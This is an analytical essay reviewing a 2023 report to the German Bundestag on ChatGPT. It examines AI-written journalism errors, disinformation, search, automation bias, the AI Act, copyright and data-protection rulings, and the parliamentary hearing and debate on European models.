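From November 2022, the American technology site CNET used an AI system to write advice articles on personal finance without labelling them. Most were faulty or plagiarised, and the editors stopped the practice after other media reported on it. The publisher of *Men's Journal* (Albrecht writes *Men's Health*) did label its AI articles, but experts found errors in them too.

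The Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tried using GPT-3 to write short information boxes on climate change. The texts contained so many invented and unsupported claims that the team found it easier and faster to research and write them itself. That result applies to a model from 2020, but the team's comparison is still sensible, because a newsroom saves time only if checking a text takes less work than writing it.

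The programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned contributions written with ChatGPT after receiving many answers that looked plausible but were wrong. The editors of the magazine Clarkesworld tried to limit the large number of stories submitted, then stopped accepting any.

These cases show that the problem occurs in quite different settings. They can't establish how often, because reporters have little reason to cover a newsroom that uses a model and checks its work carefully. The net effect is also unknown. The Stack Overflow case, for example, leaves out programmers who got a correct answer from ChatGPT and never visited the forum.

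### From cheap text to lost trust

Albrecht's main concern about democracy is that language models make text, including disinformation, easy to produce, while readers can't tell whether a person wrote it. Good writing then no longer indicates care over the content, so readers have to check the content itself, which is hardly possible with large amounts of text. In the end, people no longer know whom to hold responsible for a statement. Albrecht quotes the German Ethics Council's warning that this could reduce trust in public debate, in democratic processes and in one's own judgement. He thinks trust could fall even if nobody meant to deceive, because the models blur the line between truth and falsehood.

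There is good evidence that text now takes little effort to produce, as Clarkesworld and later arXiv experienced. Albrecht also cites an experiment in which Facebook users could hardly distinguish ChatGPT's posts from human ones, though he considers it ethically dubious because the users didn't know about it. It is also plausible, given the answers on Stack Overflow, that good writing no longer indicates reliable content. But readers can also judge a text by who published it. If they do this more, trust shifts from individual texts to publishers they know rather than declining overall. Known publishers can also lose this trust through their own actions, as the CNET case shows.

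Albrecht has only expert opinion to support the last step, the loss of trust itself. His own cases suggest that organisations react before trust is lost. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated texts, CNET stopped publishing them, and Clarkesworld closed submissions, though this also shut out honest writers.

Two influence campaigns reported by OpenAI suggest that easily generated text alone doesn't guarantee an audience. The company had banned the accounts behind them, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026). By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian operators used seven false journalist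 identities, under which about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. Their AI-written social media comments appear to have attracted little attention.

The comments apparently went largely unnoticed, while the Russian claims that did spread came from a campaign backed by an institution and its staff. This counts against the idea that volume is enough. But OpenAI can only report on campaigns it has caught, and a campaign's reach doesn't measure how much trust was lost.

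Political slant is a separate concern. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German online guide that compares users' answers to political questions with the positions of the parties. They concluded that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentally friendly, left-liberal views, and David Rozado found something similar with tests from English-speaking countries. Such studies can show a slant in the answers of a particular version, but finding out whether it changed how anyone voted would require research on voters.

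### Chatbots in place of search engines

A conventional search engine stores copies of web pages in an index and answers a query with a list of links. In 2021 Google researchers sketched an alternative in which a language model replaces the index and answers questions directly, as an expert would. Albrecht builds on this idea with a scenario in which users would save time but lose the context for judging information and get less practice in searching.

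The scenario threatens publishers' income, because they earn money from readers whom search engines send to their websites. Readers who are satisfied with a chatbot's answer do not visit those websites, even though the answer may draw on the publishers' work. German press publishers had already demanded payment for such use. Search companies also faced a risk, because a chatbot's answer could cost up to ten times as much as a normal search.

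Albrecht also describes an incident in which Google's chatbot Bard told a user that it had been shut down, several online media reported this, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then passed it on as information. The incident hints at a longer-term problem, because search systems will have fewer independent sources to draw on if publishers earn less and machines write more of the web.

Chatbots that search the web now often link to their sources, which removes one of Albrecht's objections. The links help readers check an answer, but publishers benefit only if people click on them. Measuring how much income publishers have lost requires traffic data, which a scenario doesn't provide.

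### Work, mental health and public administration

The scenarios on office work, mental health and public administration share the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's results uncritically, especially when people can't follow how the machine reached them. Albrecht expects ChatGPT's fluent language and fame to strengthen this tendency. In the office scenario, an assistant summarises meetings and emails for a team, and a colleague who missed the meeting can't easily tell if the summary contains something made up. A citizen who asks a public authority's chatbot about taxes has the same difficulty and could lose money by relying on a wrong answer.

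The danger is greatest in mental health, where GPT-3 had once advised users to kill themselves. In a study of online peer support, however, humans checked automatically written feedback, and people seeking help found it empathetic. The evidence therefore favours chatbots with human checks, but people may not keep checking carefully because of automation bias. Albrecht's evidence for this bias comes from general research on humans and machines, not from studies of ChatGPT. The bias could explain the unchecked grades in Bitkom's survey, but time pressure could explain them just as well.

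Albrecht reports that observers expected AI to change jobs more than eliminate them. They thought it could particularly affect highly qualified professions, which had previously had less reason to worry about automation. He also mentions fears of more competition and stress. ÖAW's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a brief for the Austrian parliament that ITAS helped to write, also places the risks mainly in skilled service work. It adds the risk of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer use, and stresses that forecasts remain uncertain. Deskilling would make automation bias worse, because people who no longer do a task are less able to notice the machine's mistakes.

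## The questions put to parliament and what the Bundestag did with them

In place of formal recommendations, Albrecht's last chapter, only four pages long, raises questions in four areas:

- **Regulation:** Where does existing law leave urgent gaps until the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on artificial intelligence, takes effect? Do public authorities need guidelines for using language models? Could non-binding rules work sooner?
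- **Technical development:** Can watermarks make machine-written text identifiable? What tests should a system pass before approval? Can smaller models reduce the environmental damage?
- **Exchange of knowledge:** What skills do people need to use language models critically? How can teachers and others with practical experience pool what they have learned?
- **Research policy:** How can researchers test the models meaningfully and explain their behaviour? Would continuous monitoring reveal harmful developments early?

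Albrecht considers it appropriate for the state to set the conditions for developing and using language models, because they affect how people handle knowledge and live together. He finds it especially urgent to make the models' data and behaviour more transparent, make their output recognisable as machine-made, and protect users' data effectively. He also thinks rules shared by several countries, such as the AI Act, are particularly suitable.

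### What the AI Act requires

When the paper appeared, the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. They adopted it in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on a model the information they need. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

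Stricter duties apply to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3's. Developers of such models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

This partly meets Albrecht's demand for transparency, because the detailed documentation goes to the authorities and the public gets only the summary. A researcher who suspects that a benchmark's questions were in the training data still can't check this from a list of main sources.

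The law has changed more on whether AI output must be recognisable. According to Albrecht, Germany had no general duty to label machine-written text in 2023, though exam regulations and the rules of good scientific practice often required it. The AI Act requires that people be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and that providers mark generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-detectable form. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to add the marks to systems already on the market.

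Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom that checks its AI articles badly can therefore still publish them without a label. This exception makes sense if the aim is accountability, which was one of Albrecht's concerns, but it does less for readers who want to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading.

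The AI Act leaves the protection of users' data mainly to the EU's existing data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Copyright in training data and output

Albrecht's copyright questions draw largely on the legal scholar Thomas Hoeren. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements an EU rule, allows automated analysis of protected works unless the rights holders have reserved their rights. In 2023 it was unclear whether training a language model counted as such analysis, and newspaper publishers denied that it did.

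German courts have since answered parts of the question. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures when compiling a dataset for AI training. The regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024, relying on a separate exception for scientific research, and the higher regional court upheld the result in December 2025. Because the case concerned compiling a dataset, the courts did not decide what a company may do when it trains a commercial model.

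The Munich regional court came closer to addressing that question in November 2025, when GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and lyricists, won a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorised text and the output were copies not covered by section 44b. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who typed the prompts.

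The Munich ruling supports Albrecht's earlier point that the original author's rights continue to apply if a model's output contains the original material largely unchanged. Users can hardly recognise such material without a reference to the source. The court went further and treated the memorised text inside the model as a copy, which matters more to developers because filtering the output would not remove it. Neither the Hamburg nor the Munich decision came from a supreme court, so higher courts may still decide differently.

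German law protects only the creations of natural persons, so ChatGPT cannot be an author. Albrecht adds that the person who writes a prompt might have a claim to the output if the prompt is detailed enough to contain the essential creative decisions.

Copyright can also apply to what users type in. OpenAI reserved the right to use their prompts, and exam papers are protected works. Albrecht reports that teachers therefore may not enter a student's exam answers into ChatGPT for grading. This problem has become more practical now that some German teachers grade with AI. Whether it arises depends on the service's terms and on what the student has agreed to.

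### Personal data inside a model

Training data collected from the web can include information about private individuals. After training, nobody can easily check what information a model contains, let alone correct or delete it. Yet researchers had shown that they could sometimes reconstruct passages of the training data from a model's output. Albrecht calls this highly problematic where the passages contain personal data, and notes that it was unclear whether developers could legally collect the data.

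In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities cooperate, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The authorities must assess each case, including how likely it is that someone could extract the data. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court ruled in urgent proceedings on one company's plans, so the decision does not settle whether collecting data from the whole web is legal.

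Albrecht was also concerned about what users reveal in conversation. OpenAI's privacy policy was detailed but vague about the possible misuse of such data, and some companies had banned employees from using ChatGPT. In March 2023 a technical fault briefly let users see parts of other people's conversations. A school or ministry can control this risk more easily than the contents of the training data, because it can choose a provider with stricter terms or run a model on its own computers.

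### The Bundestag before the paper

In February 2023, before TAB finished its work, the education and research ministry used ChatGPT to write an answer to Nicole Gohlke, a member for the Left Party. The Bundestag published it among the answers received in the week of 13 February, a few days after the research committee had commissioned the study. Members use written questions to hold the government to account, so the undisclosed use of a system known for inventing facts was awkward even if the answer was correct.

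In March, the government replied to questions from the right-wing AfD group in *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*. The Federal Office for Information Security, the national metrology institute and the development ministry's data lab had tested ChatGPT. The government saw great potential for language models in public administration, but wrote that the available research did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of ChatGPT's opportunities and risks. It also wrote that it could not say how the AI Act would classify the system while negotiations continued.

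This was a reasonable position in March 2023, and Albrecht reached a similar one a few weeks later. But the government's answer gave members little useful information. It listed the areas that needed attention, such as discrimination, reliability and copyright, without explaining how the problems arose or reporting what the tests had found.

The AfD also asked whether citizens cared if a journalistic text came from an algorithm. The government had no study on this. It cited a survey in which 76% of respondents found information about the author helpful in judging whether a news item was trustworthy, and inferred that people want to know whether they are dealing with an AI. The inference is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

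Another question concerned the digital minister Volker Wissing's visit to OpenAI, where he met Sam Altman. According to the Bundesregierung, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on watermarks, and Altman said that training was very expensive. They did not discuss the size, origin or price of the training data, which Albrecht wanted developers to disclose.

### The hearing of 26 April 2023

The research committee published the paper on a Friday and held its public hearing on ChatGPT the following Wednesday. Parliamentary television broadcast the hearing live. According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), the paper formed the basis for the debate.

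The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023), the agenda of the committee's 44th session, lists seven invited experts:

| Expert | Affiliation on the agenda |
|---|---|
| Steffen Albrecht | TAB |
| Dirk Engling | Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers |
| Kristian Kersting | Technical University of Darmstadt |
| Tina Klüwer | German AI Association |
| Rasmus Rothe | German AI Association |
| Judith Simon | University of Hamburg |
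| Doris Weßels | Kiel University of Applied Sciences |

The agenda lists who was invited to the hearing but doesn't show who spoke, though Weßels later confirmed that she had made a recommendation there. All six parliamentary groups had named a rapporteur for the subject. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, had two of the seven places, and no other organisation had more than one. Its two experts called for investment and for restraint in regulation, as one would expect from an industry association, but their arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

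Weßels developed her position in another statement four weeks later, for a hearing in the Bundestag's Digital Committee on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

### Who should build the models

Albrecht also describes the problem that prompted the demand for European models. He reports that just five companies, OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Meta, Runway and Nvidia, had developed the 24 best-known generative models. Few companies can afford the training, and those that do also collect data from their users, which helps them improve their products and extend their lead. Albrecht compares the danger this poses for researchers to their dependence on a few large scientific publishers.

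In *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, Klüwer (2023) made the economic argument that American and Chinese corporations owned almost all the infrastructure, while everyone else built applications on top of it. The owners earned the money from the infrastructure and set the rules. Europe had already fallen behind this way in cloud computing, and Klüwer thought it had little time left to avoid doing so again. She noted that Microsoft had invested several billion dollars in OpenAI, while the German developer Aleph Alpha had received just under 30 million euros.

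Klüwer wrote that, according to Goldman Sachs, generative AI would make the world economy grow by 7% a year, but the bank had estimated a total increase of 7% over about ten years. Her argument about dependence does not rely on this number, but the mistake makes the economic loss from falling behind look far greater.

In her May statement, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Weßels (2023) supported public funding for computing power. The committee had asked about an estimate by the German AI Association that Germany needed 300 million euros for this. Weßels argued that the government had declared AI a key technology in 2018 and should now act accordingly. She wanted ministries to combine their efforts instead of competing. She also saw opportunities in adapting existing models to particular fields, which would cost less than building a general model.

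Critics doubted that such investment could succeed. In *Stellungnahme „Ein deutsches ChatGPT“*, a statement for the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Gaida put the chances of a universal German language model at zero. He argued that the established companies were years ahead in development and had invested billions more in servers and training. In January 2023 alone, Microsoft had put another 10 billion dollars into OpenAI, more than 30 times what the German AI Association was asking for. Albrecht adds that some experts could not see how even the large companies would earn back their investment.

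Gaida has been largely right about Germany. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general models and concentrated on helping companies and authorities use AI. The French company Mistral, founded in the same month as the hearing, showed that Europeans could still build widely used models. But in late 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

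Downloadable models reduce one kind of dependence, because a foreign company cannot switch off a copy that runs on a German server, but they don't give Europeans a say in how the developer trains the next version. Albrecht mentions the publicly funded model BLOOM as a different approach, in which more than 1,000 researchers chose the training material carefully and tested for bias. He does not say whether the state should pay for more such projects.

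### How much to regulate

Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, asked for restraint in the short term. He warned that strict rules would drive development out of Europe, and compared failing to develop and use AI on a large scale to doing without computers or the internet. In the long term, he said, data protection, safety and ethics needed attention. This sequence is weak because the most urgent problems Albrecht raised already existed. A rule that comes years later does not help a pupil whose data a company has already collected.

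Klüwer argued that the use and the data matter, not the algorithm, because the same model can translate an official letter into plain language or write a fraudulent email. She wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses, close gaps in liability and require transparency in particular industries, but she firmly rejected rules for algorithms themselves.

Klüwer's approach works well when the company offering an application can control the risk, but less well when the problem lies in the underlying model. A small firm that builds a tutoring program on someone else's model can't inspect the training data for bias or find out how the developer tested the model. If the law applied only to the tutoring program, the firm would be responsible for faults it could neither see nor correct. Like Klüwer, the AI Act classifies many applications by their use, but it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose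 models.

Weßels supported openness about training data, processing and output, and praised open-source projects for largely providing it, but she worried about overregulation. She said the European Parliament's 144-page draft was hard to understand and would particularly burden small companies without large legal departments. She asked for clear roles and responsibilities, and for legal advice as part of public funding programmes.

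The experts and Albrecht all accepted some rules, and both Klüwer and Weßels wanted some form of transparency. They disagreed more about timing and the danger of acting too early than about whether to have rules. Albrecht also wanted to avoid obstructing innovation, but he asked where existing law left urgent gaps, while Klüwer stressed that it already gave good protection in many areas.

### Education, where the Bundestag has limited powers

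Klüwer opposed a general ban on AI models in schools because it would put the next generation at a disadvantage in international competition. Teachers, Klüwer argued, should instead work out which skills pupils need and which tools help pupils learn them. Albrecht also considered a general ban too sweeping, so the two largely agreed on this point. Rothe asked for support in retraining workers.

At the hearing, Weßels proposed a task force on "AI education" to spread an understanding of the technology quickly through schools and other educational institutions. The proposal was one of the few specific enough for parliament to accept or reject, and it responded directly to Albrecht's question about how people with practical experience could share that experience. Weßels also warned that the gap between learners would widen if some institutions could not offer language models that complied with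 data protection law.

The federal states, not the federal government, are responsible for schools in Germany, as the government had pointed out in its answer to the AfD in March. So the committee could not write rules for classrooms, though it could draw attention to the problem and support research. Weßels (2023) repeated her recommendation of a task force in slides for the German Ethics Council that December.

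### Traces of the paper after the hearing

The Bundestag returned to the subject many times. In November 2023 its budget committee asked the education and research ministry for a plan to raise productivity with AI, with special attention to the opportunities and risks of ChatGPT and similar tools, according to the BMBF's *Bericht über die Erstellung eines Konzepts zur Steigerung von Produktivität und Effizienz* (2024). The research committee discussed the ministry's AI action plan the same month, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023). In May 2024 the Digital Committee held a hearing on how much freedom Germany had in applying the AI Act, according to the *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024).

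None of this is evidence of the paper's influence. By late 2023 ChatGPT was so widely used that committees would have discussed it anyway, and Albrecht had taken the demand for transparency from an existing debate.

The experts' written statements contain no sign of the paper. Klüwer and Rothe don't mention it, understandably, since it had appeared only five days before the hearing. Weßels doesn't mention it in May either, though she refers to her own statement for the April hearing. She ends by quoting a phrase about balancing openness to innovation with standards for trustworthy AI, and the same phrase appears in the government's answer to the AfD.

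At least one publication outside parliament clearly cites the paper. *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* (2023), an article in a German library journal, summarises the paper's contents and mentions the public discussion that followed. The article uses the paper as an overview of the field, as Albrecht intended. Albrecht also presented the subject in Vienna in June 2023, according to TAB.

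The Austrian parliament received its own briefing, ÖAW's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), in May 2023. ITAS, the institute that runs TAB, helped write it. Knowledge may well have passed between the two projects through colleagues, but the institute's involvement in both does not prove that the Austrian briefing drew on Albrecht's paper.

Albrecht noted that Germany had hardly discussed how parties and parliaments might use language models for their own work. This has since become more relevant to members themselves. Juerss's *Should AI be used in the German parliament?* describes a later controversy over politicians who used AI without disclosing it. The Gohlke case had raised the same problem in February 2023, before Albrecht's paper appeared.

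No Bundestag decision is known to be based on the paper. Its best-documented effect is on TAB itself, which has said that the ChatGPT project helped prompt TA-Kompakt, a new short format for its studies.
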